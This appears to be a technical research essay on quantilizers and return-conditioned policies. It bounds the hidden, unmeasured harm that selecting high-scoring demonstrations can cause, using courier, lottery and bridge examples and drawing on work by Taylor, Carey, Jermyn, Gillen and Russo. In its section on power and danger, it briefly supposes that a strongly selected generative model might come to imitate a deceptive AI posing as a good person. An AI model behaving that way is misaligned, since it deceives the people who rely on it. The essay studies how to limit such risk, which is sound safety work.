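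The identity still holds in the last row. Conditioning on at least 100 points gives a quantilizer over complete plays, with q = 0.005, and every play in it wins 100 points. But no policy can produce that distribution, because the agent can choose to buy the ticket but can't control the draw. An agent that copies the ticket purchase has a 1% chance of earning 100 points, twice the demonstrators' 0.5%, but its average return is less than a fifth of theirs.

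When the outcome of each action is certain, expected and realized returns are the same, so the two rankings agree. They can also agree approximately when luck is small compared with the differences between actions. Otherwise, a threshold-conditioned policy is not a quantilizer over actions in Taylor's sense, because it reweights every action by its probability of clearing the threshold instead of cutting off the worse actions.

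Optimization researchers encountered this problem before return-conditioned policies existed. The cross-entropy method samples candidate solutions from a distribution, scores them, keeps the best few percent, shifts the distribution toward these and repeats. According to *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles*, when the scores are noisy this procedure optimizes a quantile of the score rather than its expected value. That quantile is roughly the score that a solution exceeds in its luckiest few percent of trials.

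The lottery shows why. If a share p of the plays are lottery tickets, winning tickets make up 0.01 × p of all plays. After keeping the top share q, the lottery's new share is 0.01 × p / q, as long as this is below 1. With q = 2%, the lottery's share halves every round until the safe option has taken over. With q = 1%, it never changes. With q = 0.5%, it doubles every round until the lottery has taken over. The procedure compares the options only at their top 2% or top 0.5% of outcomes. The lottery always pays 100 in its top 0.5% of outcomes, so it beats the safe option there, and its average of 1 point has no effect on the result.

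The same paper's remedy, Proportional CE, effectively optimizes the expected value. Goschin, Littman and Ackley report a parallel result for evolutionary algorithms in *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization*. In a model with an infinitely large population, truncation selection, which keeps only the top scorers, optimizes order statistics (such as the best of several scores), while selection in proportion to score optimizes the expected score. Proportional selection corresponds to Russo's weighting with g(R) = R. In the lottery example, it gives the 100 safe plays a total weight of 1,000 and the winning ticket a weight of 100. The policy then buys a ticket 9% of the time and earns 9.2 points on average. A threshold of 10 gives a higher average, but proportional weighting doesn't require choosing a good threshold.

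An engineer could also stay closer to Taylor's definition by averaging the recorded returns for each action before ranking. The averages are then 10 for the safe option and 1 for the lottery. This is easy with two actions and many plays, but in a long game most situations occur only once, so a program would have to learn to estimate the averages.

Experiments on quantilizers don't necessarily take this step. In Carey's theory, the options for a task with many steps are whole policies, and their utility is the return over an episode. In the experiments, the quantilizer ranks the demonstrations by the reward they attained and imitates the top share, which is a threshold on realized returns. Carey names two other differences from the theory. The program has only a sample from the base distribution, and the trained network only approximates the quantilizer.

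### Three ways to ask for a high return

Conditioning on a high return can mean several things. In a comment under *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Sam Marks distinguishes satisficer, quantilizer and optimizer approaches for agents that imitate their data.

In the satisficer version, the user picks a fixed return that would be good enough, such as 100, and keeps conditioning on it even if the policy's behavior later changes. In the quantilizer version, the user takes a percentile of the returns seen so far, such as the 95th, conditions on that return, and updates it as new data arrive. In the optimizer version, the program gives higher returns exponentially more weight. Marks regards this version as much more aggressive than the others.

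As worded, the first two both condition on an exact return. They differ in whether the target moves, and neither includes returns above it. Marks's comment, however, describes the quantilizer as conditioning on a reward in the top 5% of those observed before, which is a threshold. If 1,000 recorded plays all have different scores, conditioning on the top 5% keeps fifty plays and makes each 20 times more probable, while conditioning on the exact 95th-percentile score keeps one play and makes it 1,000 times more probable.

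A trained network conditioned on exactly the 95th-percentile return would generalize from neighboring scores and imitate a band around that percentile. The band would fall partly below the cutoff that a 0.05-quantilizer would use, and it would probably exclude the very best plays. Excluding them lowers the return somewhat, but it would also exclude a glitch that scores far higher than everything else. Only the threshold wording makes the policy a quantilizer over returns. The exact wording has the same moving target as a quantilizer but lacks the 1/q cap that goes with a share of 5%.

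Marks points out that the construction is trivial with labeled data, since every training example comes with its reward. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* mostly considers a harder case, a language model trained on human text without reward labels. Its simple method is to sample several outputs from the model and return the best one.

Taking the best of several samples is close to quantilizing but not the same, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* treats the two as separate decision rules. With ten samples, there is a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance that all of them fall outside the top 10%. Assuming no ties, the best of ten ranks at the 91st percentile on average, while a 0.1-quantilizer averages the 95th. Both make an output at most ten times more probable than it was under the base distribution, so the quantilizer achieves a higher average rank under the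 same limit.

Given the threshold, a program can sample exactly from the top share q by drawing outputs until one meets it. This takes 1/q draws on average, or ten for the top 10% and a thousand for the top 0.1%. A return-conditioned policy avoids the repeated draws because it needs only one network pass per action.

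## How much hidden cost each kind of conditioning can allow

An engineer who picks a return target can't see the hidden cost of the plays it selects, but can count what share of the demonstrations those plays make up. That share is enough to bound the hidden cost.

### Deriving the bound

Let K be any set of plays to keep, and let m be its probability under the base distribution. K could be the plays that earned at least 3 points, the plays that earned exactly 3, or the plays that took place on a Tuesday.

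1. Conditioning on K gives every play in K the probability β(τ) / m and every other play zero. So no play becomes more than 1/m times as probable as it was.
2. The expected hidden cost is the sum, over all plays, of probability times cost. After conditioning, it equals the sum of β(τ) × c(τ) over the plays in K, divided by m.
3. Hidden cost is never negative. Adding the plays outside K to that sum can therefore only increase it, and the sum over all plays is the demonstrators' own average cost, written c̄ below.

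The result is

E_β[c | K] ≤ c̄ / m

This gives a factor of 10 for the top 10%, which MIRI also reports for Taylor's quantilizer, and a factor of 100 for the top 1%. The engineer doesn't need to know what the hidden cost is, because the limit holds for trampled flowers and market crashes at the same time. The limit also applies to probabilities. If c is 1 for plays that end in a disaster and 0 for all others, a disaster that happens once in a million demonstrations happens at most once in 100,000 plays from the top 10%.

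Jeremy Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, proves the same bound for any reweighting of the base distribution, with the average weight divided by the largest weight in place of m. For the exponential weighting in the three-round courier game, the bound is 3.08. It rises to about 980 when one play in a thousand triggers the 20-point glitch.

Engineers may prefer a gradual threshold, because a weight that jumps from 0 to 1 can cause problems for training algorithms. Benjamin Kolb's project proposal *Scalable Soft Optimization* therefore uses an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 around r. In the three-round game with r = 4, one such curve gives returns of 3, 4, 5 and 6 the weights 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. The limit is 2.08, compared with 1.67 for the hard threshold, and the average return is almost the same (4.69 compared with 4.67).

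### Exact returns and bands

The bound covers exact returns and bands as well as thresholds, but m differs. An exact target keeps fewer plays than a threshold at the same value if any play scored higher, so its limit is looser. The table shows this for the three-round game under two assumptions about the flower beds. In one, every park crossing does one unit of damage. In the other, only "road, road, park" does any damage, 6.67 units each time. The demonstrators' average damage is 1 in both cases.

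| Request | Share of plays (m) | Limit on average damage | Damage if every crossing counts | Damage if one route does it all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 4 | 0.3 | 3.33 | 1.00 | 3.33 |
| 4 or 5 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| At least 4 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

If every crossing counts as damage, conditioning on the exact return has the loosest limit on damage but does the least. Conditioning on the threshold reaches its limit because the plays it keeps include all of the demonstrators' crossings. If one route does all the damage, every request reaches its limit, so the exact return does the most damage. The limit is a worst case, so a request with a looser limit can still do less damage.

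If returns are continuous, an exact return has base probability zero, so 1/m is infinite and the bound doesn't limit the hidden cost. Suppose the plays within 0.001 points of the target are one in 100,000 and cause all the hidden cost. If the demonstrators' average cost is 1, those plays cost an average of 100,000 each. As the interval narrows, the cost per play can grow without limit while the demonstrators' average stays at 1.

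With finite data, the limit is finite but may be too high to be useful. If 1,000 plays all have different scores, conditioning on an exact score allows up to 1,000 times the average cost. A trained network also learns from plays with neighboring scores, which raises the effective m by an unknown amount, so the engineer can't calculate the limit.

Very harmful exact targets must be rare among the demonstrators' returns, though. Averaging the cost of each exact target over those returns gives c̄ again, so if the target is the return of a randomly drawn play, the chance that it has a cost of ten times c̄ or more is at most 10%. This bound helps little in practice, because users usually ask for high returns. These are often rare, and a rare return can have a very high cost without raising the demonstrators' average much.

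### What only a threshold achieves

Any set of plays with the same m has the same limit on hidden cost. A user might still prefer the set of top-scoring plays because of Taylor's optimality theorem, which states that if no play may become more than 1/q times as probable as it is under the base distribution, no distribution has a higher expected return than the q-quantilizer.

In the proof, each play τ can have probability at most β(τ) / q. The quantilizer gets the highest average return by giving the best play its maximum probability, then the next best, and so on down the ranking until the probabilities add to 1. Any other distribution puts some probability on a lower-scoring play while a higher-scoring play is below its maximum, so moving some of that probability to the higher-scoring play raises the average.

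The limit on the likelihood ratio follows from not knowing the cost. Suppose a designer requires the expected cost to be at most 1/q times the demonstrators' cost for every cost function that is never negative. If some play were more than 1/q times as probable as it was for the demonstrators, a cost that fell only on that play would break the rule. The designer's requirement is therefore equivalent to the limit on the likelihood ratio. As a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* summarizes the theorem, if all you know about the cost is that a base policy keeps it limited on average, you can't do better than quantilization at earning reward under a constraint on worst-case expected cost.

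In the three-round game, conditioning on a return of exactly 4 allows up to 3.33 times the demonstrators' hidden cost and earns 4 points. Conditioning on a return of at least 5 has the same limit but earns 5.33 points on average. Conditioning on a return of 4 or 5 allows up to twice the demonstrators' cost and averages 4.4 points, while sampling from the top 50% has the same limit and averages 4.8. Exponential weighting has a limit of 3.08 times the demonstrators' cost and averages 4.77 points, while a quantilizer with that limit would average 5.23.

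The theorem also helps with choosing the threshold. In Carey's version of Taylor's guarantee, if the score leaves out only harm, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average return minus c̄/q. The next table applies this to the three-round game, with hidden cost measured in points.

| Request | q | Average return | Guarantee if c̄ = 0.1 | Guarantee if c̄ = 0.5 | Guarantee if c̄ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
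| Any return | 1 | 4.00 | 3.90 | 3.50 | 2.00 |
| At least 4 | 0.6 | 4.67 | 4.50 | 3.83 | 1.33 |
| At least 5 | 0.3 | 5.33 | 5.00 | 3.67 | −1.33 |
| At least 6 | 0.1 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 | −14.00 |

The best threshold falls as the demonstrators do more harm. At an average cost of 2 points, plain imitation has the best guarantee. For a share between two rows, the guarantee always lies between the values in those rows, so a plain return threshold can always achieve the best guarantee without splitting ties.

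The theorem's relevance depends on how well its assumptions fit. A commenter under Gillen's post points out that nearly every method of restraining an optimizer, including a KL penalty, is optimal for some worst-case problem, and that what matters is which problem we want to solve. Taylor's problem fits a designer who trusts the demonstrators on average and knows nothing else about the harm. A designer who suspects that harm is more common at certain scores has more information than the theorem uses.

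### The same harm in two places

The next example has two datasets of 1,000 trajectories each. Both have 995 harmless trajectories, 950 of which score 20 or less, and five harmful ones that cost 200 each, so the base average cost is 1. In dataset A, the other 45 harmless trajectories score 30 and the harmful ones score 100. In dataset B, the other 45 harmless trajectories score 40 and the harmful ones score 30.

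| Request | Dataset | Trajectories kept | Limit on cost | Actual cost | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30 | A | 50 | 20 | 20 | 37 |
| At least 30 | B | 50 | 20 | 20 | 39 |
| Exactly 30 | A | 45 | 22.2 | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly 30 | B | 5 | 200 | 200 | 30 |

Conditioning on a return of at least 30 gives a hidden cost of 20 in both datasets, because it keeps all fifty trajectories, five of them harmful. Conditioning on an exact return gives a hidden cost of either 0 or 200. The threshold's distribution is a weighted average of the distributions for the exact returns it covers, so its hidden cost is the same weighted average of their hidden costs. This is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 200 = 20 in A and 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 0 = 20 in B.

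An engineer who sees only the scores can still use the counts to limit the hidden cost. In B, only five trajectories scored exactly 30, so the limit for that target is 200, which is a reason not to use it. In A, 45 trajectories scored 30, so the limit is 22.2, slightly above the threshold's 20. A's scores don't guarantee that the exact target is harmless, because they don't show which trajectories are harmful. If five of the 45 were the harmful ones, the hidden cost would be 22.2 for exactly 30 and still 20 for at least 30.

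A threshold that is set too high can be just as bad. In A, conditioning on a return of at least 100 keeps only the five harmful trajectories, giving a hidden cost of 200. For the guarantee, the share of the data that a request keeps matters more than whether the request is exact.

### Cutting off the top few percent

Dataset A suggests a change to the quantilizer. If the most extreme scores are the most suspicious, the agent could sample from the top 10% but leave out the top 1%. *Would it help to cut off the top few percent*, a page on the AI risk question-and-answer site AISafety.info, says this would probably make a quantilizer-like system safer, but that "there isn't a provable guarantee" and that a proof would probably need many extra assumptions.

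The quantilizer's proof also limits the expected hidden cost of sampling from a band of returns. The top 10% without the top 1% is a band with m = 0.09, so its expected hidden cost is at most 11.1 times the demonstrators' cost, compared with 10 times for the whole top 10%. In general, leaving the top fraction t out of the top fraction q gives a limit of 1/(q − t) times the demonstrators' cost, so the guarantee gets much weaker as t approaches q. For example, sampling from the top 10% without the top 9% allows up to 100 times the demonstrators' cost.

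What has no general proof is that the cut lowers the cost, and this may be what AISafety.info means. The expected cost of the top share q is an average over the slice that the cut removes and the rest:

cost of top q = (t/q) × cost of removed slice + (1 − t/q) × cost of the rest

Removing the slice lowers the hidden cost exactly when that slice is more harmful on average than the rest. The scores alone can't confirm this assumption.

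If the agent samples from the top 5% but leaves out the top 0.5%, it excludes the five trajectories with the highest returns. In dataset A, these are the harmful ones, so excluding them lowers the average cost from 20 to 0 and the average return from 37 to 30. In dataset B, they are harmless trajectories with a return of 40, so excluding them raises the average cost from 20 to 22.2 and lowers the average return only from 39 to 38.9.

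A small cut can therefore remove all of the hidden cost, and at worst it multiplies that cost by q / (q − t), here 1.11. I expect it to be worthwhile for most designers who fear glitches, as long as the cut is small compared with the share that remains.

Gillen works out when a cut is the best choice, not just one that limits hidden cost. The designer has an uncertain estimate of each policy's value and a guarantee that the estimate is reliable on average for ordinary behavior. Gillen looks for the distribution of policies that does best if the true values are as bad as that guarantee permits. If the guarantee limits the average gap between estimated and true value, the best distribution is always a quantilizer, as Taylor had found. Gillen's own guarantee limits how surprising the true values can be, given the estimate and its uncertainty. The best distribution then sometimes leaves out the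 policies with the highest estimates, because those estimates are too noisy.

Suppose a play that scores 30 is certainly worth between 28 and 30, while a play that scores 100 could be worth anything from 0 to 100. A quantilizer that ranks plays by their worst case, here 28 and 0, puts the 30-point plays first, which amounts to selecting a band of original scores. Gillen's calculation is harder than this simplified case because the worst case also changes with the distribution that the agent chooses.

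### When the score omits benefits as well as harm

The third step of the derivation assumes that hidden cost is never negative, which means the score can leave out harms but not benefits. This isn't always realistic. For example, a courier who crosses the park might stop to help an injured jogger, which earns no points.

Carey therefore works with a hidden reward, which is positive for benefits that the score misses and negative for harm. Suppose no play has a hidden reward above b, and the demonstrators' average hidden reward is at least −c̄. The shortfall from the maximum, b minus the hidden reward, is never negative, so the original argument applies to it. The demonstrators' average shortfall is at most b + c̄, and a quantilizer's is at most (b + c̄) / q. So

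average hidden reward of the quantilizer ≥ b − (b + c̄) / q

With c̄ = 1 and q = 0.1, the worst case is −10 if b is 0 and −55 if b is 5. The guarantee is much weaker in the second case because unmeasured benefits can offset harm in the demonstrators' average. If 90% of plays have a hidden reward of 5 and the top-scoring 10% have −55, the average is −1 and the demonstrators look almost harmless, but a quantilizer that samples only from the top 10% gets −55 every time. The same formula holds for exact returns and bands, with m in place of q.

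Carey then works out which strategy has the best guarantee under other assumptions.

| What the score can omit | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Unlimited harm, limited benefit | A quantilizer, with plain imitation as the case q = 1 |
| Limited harm, unlimited benefit | Either plain imitation or plain maximization |
| Unlimited harm and unlimited benefit | Plain imitation |

If harm has a limit and benefit doesn't, then in a quantilizer's worst case every play it keeps does the maximum harm, and the plays it drops are beneficial enough to make the demonstrators look good on average. The quantilizer then does as much harm as a maximizer would and gets a lower score.

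If the hidden reward has no limit in either direction, even a small departure from the demonstrators can be disastrous. Suppose the demonstrators choose each of two routes half the time, and a policy chooses the first 60% of the time. If the first route has a hidden reward of −N and the second +N, the demonstrators average zero and the policy averages −0.2N, which gets worse without limit as N grows. In two of the three tasks that Carey tested, the hidden reward is unlimited in both directions, so a quantilizer has no theoretical guarantee in those tasks.

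MIRI mentions Taylor's related finding that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low expected utility. The benefits and harms of the demonstrators' actions may then roughly cancel, and selecting only some of those actions can keep the harms and lose the benefits.

A commenter under *Quantilizers and Generative Models* says that the hidden cost of each action needs an upper limit. Adam Jermyn, who wrote the post, agrees and doubts that useful limits exist. The proof requires only that the demonstrators' average hidden cost be small, so a single play can be arbitrarily harmful if it is rare enough. But Jermyn's doubt also applies to the average, because a few recordings can't reveal a harm that is both very rare and very large.

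### Whether the demonstrations are safe

A bound of 10 times the demonstrators' cost is only reassuring if that cost is small. Kolb assumes that most trajectories from the reference policy are harmless, but the harmful share must also be small compared with m, the fraction of the data that conditioning keeps. If a share h of the demonstrations is harmful, the share after conditioning can be as high as h/m, or 100% if h is at least m. In the two datasets, 99.5% of trajectories are harmless, so h = 0.005. Conditioning on the top 5% can then produce harmful trajectories up to 10% of the time, and a request that keeps only 0.5% of the data can produce only harmful ones.

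Testing doesn't easily rule out a large hidden cost. If people check 1,000 random outputs of a generative model and find no disaster, the true disaster rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. An agent that samples from the top 1% of the model's outputs could then cause a disaster in up to about 30% of its attempts.

Jermyn considers a language model trained on human writing and prompted to describe how a good person would accomplish some task. The model might imitate someone who mistakenly believes they are good, or a well-meaning biologist whose invention happens to make engineered pandemics more likely. Jermyn expects such a model to be nearly as safe as a human, and not much more powerful than one.

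MIRI's examples depend on the same premise. A quantilizer meant to cure cancer is unlikely to do so by giving patients another fatal illness, as long as such plans are very rare in the base distribution. But if the demonstrations include many of these plans, selecting for low cancer rates may well make them more common.

All these limits also assume that the agent can reproduce the conditional distribution over whole plays, but it may not be able to when the outcome depends partly on luck.

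### Whether power and danger rise together

Jermyn argues that quantilizing adds little to a generative model, because a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model to the extent that it is more powerful. A smaller q selects better outputs, but they are also less likely under the distribution we trust. With few samples, the model might imitate a capable biologist who could be alive today, but with many, it might imitate a biologist more capable than any who exists, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a good biologist.

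Selection is usually measured in bits as log₂(1/q), the number of times the agent halves the set of options to reach the top fraction q. Sampling from the top 0.1% amounts to about 10 bits, but it allows 1,000 times the demonstrators' hidden cost and takes 1,000 draws on average. Each further bit doubles both the permitted hidden cost and the number of draws. As a very rough intuition, Gillen compares a 0.001-quantilizer over human behavior to the best one in 1,000 humans.

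Jermyn's argument is correct about the guarantee, since the same factor 1/q measures how selective the agent is and how much harm the guarantee allows. But the actual harm doesn't have to rise with selectivity. In dataset B, raising the threshold from 30 to 40 removes the harmful trajectories and lowers the cost from 20 to 0. In dataset A, raising it from 30 to 100 increases the cost from 20 to 200. Whether harm rises with selectivity depends on how harm and score are related in the data, and the theorem makes no assumption about that relationship.

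A commenter on the post argues that Jermyn makes the wrong comparison. In the commenter's view, quantilizers are supposed to be safer than agents that don't imitate anyone, when the training data are safe and the task needs little filtering, and nobody proposed them as a way to make generative models safer. The commenter also expects the trade-off between filtering and safety to matter less than the possibility that the training data were unsafe to begin with. This seems right for moderate values of q. If the top 10% is enough for the task, the factor of 10 matters little when the demonstrators' hidden cost is tiny, and when that cost is huge, imitating them is already unsafe without the extra factor.

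The same commenter suggests training a second model on the filtered outputs to reduce the computation. This requires fewer draws but doesn't change the limit on hidden cost, which depends on m and not on how the agent produces its samples.

Taylor's paper also proposes "targeted-impact" quantilization, which is meant to gain more of the benefits of maximizing without a proportional rise in cost. As MIRI describes it, the designer requires the quantilizer to have low impact only in a specified domain, rather than overall. Jermyn could not see where the improvement comes from, since the resulting algorithm appeared to be the same as ordinary quantilization. Jermyn asked readers for an explanation, but none of the replies gave one.

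Marks suggests improving the model gradually by repeatedly asking for pretty good results and adding the model's outputs to its training data, so that what counts as "pretty good" rises over time. Marks is unsure whether this is safer. Jermyn thinks a gradual path might avoid a sudden switch from imitating humans to imitating a deceptive AI, but doesn't find this very comforting, because there could also be a continuous path from an ordinary human to a dangerous model.

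Selecting gradually over several rounds doesn't tighten the bound. If each round keeps the top half of the previous round's outputs, the hidden cost can at most double each round. After ten rounds the limit is 1,024 times the original demonstrators' cost, about the same as for a single selection of the top 0.1%. However, people can inspect the outputs between rounds and stop, which a single selection doesn't allow.

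## What changes when the policy acts step by step

The limits on hidden cost apply to a distribution over complete plays. A return-conditioned policy instead chooses one action at a time, observing each result before choosing again. This makes no difference in a game without luck, but in a game with luck the policy's hidden cost can be many times the limit, whether the user asks for exactly r or for at least r.

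### The rule for a single step

The earlier rules for a single action also apply in the middle of a play, once the return-to-go g replaces the full target. If G is the return that a demonstrator went on to earn from the current step, the policy takes action a in state s with probability

β(a | s) × P(G = g | s, a) / P(G = g | s) for an exact target

β(a | s) × P(G ≥ g | s, a) / P(G ≥ g | s) for a threshold

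Subtracting each reward from the target g as it is earned leaves the request unchanged. If a courier has earned 2 points towards a target of at least 3, they finish with at least 3 if and only if they earn at least 1 in the remaining rounds.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this subtraction as closed-loop control, because the network responds to the rewards and states that occur instead of writing out a complete plan at the start. For networks that read the history of the play, Schmidhuber has the program rewrite the earlier commands to match what happened, so the network reads a past in which every result agreed with its command.

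To compare the two rules, suppose the courier can also rest for a round, which earns nothing. In every round, 20% of the demonstrators rest, 50% take the road for 1 point and 30% cross the park for 2 points, regardless of their earlier choices. The table gives the policy's next action when two rounds remain.

| Points still to earn | Exact target: rest / road / park | Threshold: rest / road / park |
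|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 0% / 0% / 100% |
| 3 | 0% / 50% / 50% | 0% / 38% / 62% |
| 2 | 16% / 68% / 16% | 8% / 53% / 39% |
| 1 | 50% / 50% / 0% | 17% / 52% / 31% |
| 0 | 100% / 0% / 0% | 20% / 50% / 30% |

The two rules give the same policy when only the maximum return can meet the remaining target. As the remaining target shrinks, the threshold policy moves back towards the demonstrators' usual behaviour, while the exact policy moves towards resting.

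### After the policy has met the target

If rewards are never negative, every continuation earns at least 0, so once g reaches zero, P(G ≥ g) is 1 both before and after any action. The threshold rule then reduces to β(a | s), ordinary demonstrator behavior. The exact rule instead keeps only continuations that earn nothing more. In the example, only 4% of demonstrators rest in both remaining rounds, so the exact policy makes that ending 25 times as common as it is among demonstrators.

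The courier with the exact target stops when the job is done, which is mild in the sense of not pushing beyond the request. The courier with the threshold carries on as the demonstrators would and earns another 2.2 points on average. It isn't trying for those points, since it crosses the park no more often than the demonstrators do.

Conditioning on an exact return can also produce stranger behavior than conditioning on a threshold. In CartPole, a policy earns a point for every step that it keeps a pole balanced on a cart, and the episode ends when the pole falls. To score exactly 100, the policy has to let the pole fall after step 100. If the demonstrators rarely dropped it at that moment, the policy imitates a rare mistake. A policy conditioned on a return of at least 100 keeps balancing as well as the demonstrators did.

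The policy goes back to ordinary behavior only if rewards are never negative. If the courier can also lose points for late parcels, a policy with g = 0 can still fall below the threshold, so the threshold rule keeps favoring actions that avoid losses until the play ends.

A policy that maximizes the chance of reaching a threshold, as in *R2L*, has no ordinary behavior to return to once reaching the threshold is certain. Every action then succeeds with probability 1, so the objective scores them all equally, and the search could settle on a harmless action or a destructive one.

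Trained networks may follow neither rule. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) reports the return-to-go during 100 runs of a Decision Transformer for each of several targets. The return-to-go fell in a nearly straight line and ended far below zero, because the network kept scoring at much the same pace after it met the target, as if the target made little difference. The paper's modified network scored more slowly as the return-to-go shrank, and its return-to-go ended close to zero.

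When rewards are never negative, no training example contains a return-to-go below zero, so a network that has already earned more than its target receives an input that never appeared in training. For a threshold, an engineer can fix this by replacing negative values with zero, because "at least −5" and "at least 0" both include every continuation. This doesn't work for an exact target, because no continuation can bring the courier's total back down to it.

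The difference also matters when someone does measure harm. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a version of the Decision Transformer that takes a second target, for the total safety cost, and subtracts each step's cost from it. Users typically set this target to the highest cost they will accept, but conditioning on that exact total makes the policy aim for the full amount. Suppose the limit is two trampled flower beds, and the courier has trampled none with two rounds left. The exact rule imitates demonstrators who went on to trample two. The user meant "at most two", which is a threshold that sets a maximum.

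### Without luck, the steps multiply out

In a game without luck, each action leads to one definite next state and reward. The chance of success right after an action is then the same as the chance of success in the next state. Write V₁, V₂ and so on for the demonstrators' chance of reaching the threshold from each state along a play. The threshold policy produces the play with probability

β(a₁ | s₁) × (V₂ / V₁) × β(a₂ | s₂) × (V₃ / V₂) × …

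Each intermediate V appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. The last V is 1 because the play reached the threshold, and the first is β(R ≥ r), the demonstrators' overall chance of reaching it. This leaves β(τ) / β(R ≥ r), the threshold distribution over complete plays, so the policy is still a quantilizer. With "=" in place of "≥", the same steps give the distribution conditioned on an exact return.

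The original two-round courier game with a target of at least 3 confirms this. In round 1 the policy crosses the park with probability 0.3 × 1 / 0.5 = 0.6. After crossing the park, it needs only 1 more point, so it follows the demonstrators, who chose the road two thirds of the time after a park opening. "Park, road" therefore has probability 0.4 and "park, park" 0.2. The policy opens with the road with probability 0.4, and then it needs 2 points and must cross the park. These are the same probabilities as in a random draw from the fifty plays that earned at least 3.

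Russo points out that text generation is a game of this type. A language model's action is to choose the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the next state is the text with that token added. The quantilizer identity therefore holds for a language model that generates text on its own, without replies from a person or a website.

The cancellation also requires the state to contain everything that influenced the demonstrators' choices. In round 2, they crossed the park a third of the time after a park opening and two sevenths of the time after a road opening. A policy given only the round number and the return-to-go learns the average, 30%. It then produces "park, road" with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which is 2.1 times the base probability and slightly over the limit of 2. Russo notes that the state may need to include the complete history when the recordings come from several people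 with different habits. Transformers make this practical because they can take the history as input.

Changing the return-to-go update breaks the identity more seriously. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) proposes dropping the subtraction and conditioning each step on the highest return-to-go in the data for the current state. This allows "stitching", or joining the good part of one recording to the good part of another. Brandfonbrener and colleagues argue that ordinary return conditioning can't do this in general, even with unlimited data.

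For example, suppose 50 recorded couriers cross the park and then take the road, and 50 do the reverse, so all of them earn 3 points. The best recorded return-to-go in round 2 is 2 points, from crossing the park, so a policy that sees only the round always crosses the park then. Half of its plays cross the park twice and earn 4 points. No recorded courier did this, so its base probability is zero and the likelihood ratio has no finite limit. If the flower beds recover from one crossing but not from two, the demonstrators' low average damage doesn't limit the damage this policy can do.

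### How bad luck breaks the limit

Suppose the courier must cross a river. On 90% of days the bridge is closed, and the only way to deliver on time is to drive through someone's garden, which 1% of the demonstrators do. On the other days the bridge is open and everyone delivers on time. A delivery earns 1 point if it is on time and 0 otherwise, and driving through the garden has a hidden cost of 1.

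The demonstrators deliver on time in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 10.9% of plays. When the policy acts step by step, conditioning on success can multiply the hidden cost by more than the 1/0.109, or about 9.2, that this rate would suggest. When the bridge is closed, every on-time demonstrator drove through the garden, so the conditioned policy always does too.

| Behavior | Bridge closed | Drives through the garden | On time |
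|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 90% | 0.9% | 10.9% |
| Random draw from the on-time plays | 8.3% | 8.3% | 100% |
| Return-conditioned policy | 90% | 90% | 100% |

A random draw from the on-time recordings stays within the limit, since 8.3% is 9.2 times 0.9%. This is mainly because most of those recordings come from days when the bridge was open. The policy can't open the bridge, so it finds it closed as often as the demonstrators did, and its hidden cost is 100 times theirs.

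The general formula shows where the two part ways. After each action, luck moves the chance of success from its value right after the action to its value in the state that follows. Let L be the new chance divided by the old one, so that L is above 1 for good luck and below 1 for bad luck. The policy's probability of a complete play is

(β(τ) / β(R ≥ r)) / (L₁ × L₂ × …)

Without luck, every L is 1 and the policy matches the threshold distribution. When the bridge is closed, L is 0.01/0.109 = 0.092, and the likelihood ratio becomes 9.2/0.092 = 100. When the bridge is open, L is 9.2 and the ratio falls to 1. Compared with the threshold distribution, the policy therefore produces too few plays that succeed by luck and too many that succeed because a rare action made up for bad luck.

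The gap can grow with the length of the game. If the courier has to cross two such rivers in a row and be on time at both, the limit for complete plays is about 84, but the policy makes a play with two ruined gardens 10,000 times as common as before.

An engineer can restore the limit by capping how much the policy raises the probability of any action. If the policy is capped at driving through the garden 9.2% of the time when the bridge is closed, the hidden cost is again 9.2 times the demonstrators'. But the courier is then on time in only 18.3% of plays instead of 100%, because almost all of the improvement came from driving through the garden, which the limit was meant to restrain.

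With only two possible scores, an exact target and a threshold give the same policy. They differ if 9% of the demonstrators who face a closed bridge take a ferry, which is harmless and earns 2 points because it is faster. When the bridge is closed, a policy with a target of at least 1 takes the ferry 90% of the time and the garden 10%, while a policy with a target of exactly 1 always takes the garden. Even the threshold policy makes the garden 10 times as likely as it is among these demonstrators, which exceeds the policy's limit of 1/0.19, or 5.3.

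The exact target isn't always worse. If the ferry earned 1 point and the garden 2, the exact policy would never choose the garden, while the threshold policy would still choose it 10% of the time. But in every state, the chance of earning at least g is no smaller than the chance of earning exactly g. So the largest factor by which a threshold can raise an action's probability is never greater than the largest factor for an exact target.

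Luck also makes the policy harder to train. A thousand recordings contain about 109 on-time deliveries, and the bridge was closed in nine of them. The policy must learn from those nine how to act when the bridge is closed, which is 90% of days. Russo proves a bound on the loss from imperfect training that depends on the mismatch between the states in successful recordings and the states the policy later visits. The mismatch disappears in games without luck.

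### What Russo's theorem guarantees

Russo writes that exact success conditioning cannot "degrade performance or induce dangerous distribution shift". The result holds, but performance here means the success rate. The theorem does not cover harm that the success label leaves out, so it does not contradict the bridge example.

The argument for the success rate is short. Let Q(a) be the demonstrators' chance of success after action a, and V their chance before it, which is the average of Q over their actions. The conditioned policy takes a with probability β(a | s) × Q(a) / V. If it makes one choice in this way and the demonstrators finish the play, the chance of success is

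Σ β(a | s) × Q(a)² / V

The average of a squared quantity is never below the square of its average, so this is at least V²/V = V. Conditioning one choice therefore never lowers the expected return. Since that holds in every state, conditioning the next choice doesn't lower it either, and so on to the end of the play. Russo shows that the relative gain from any state is at least what the first choice contributes.

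Russo also extends the earlier χ² result from a single state to a complete game. The conditioned policy then maximizes a first-order estimate of the gain, which leaves out the effect of visiting different states. The limit is on a weighted sum of the states' χ² divergences, where each state's weight is the average number of times successful demonstrations visit it.

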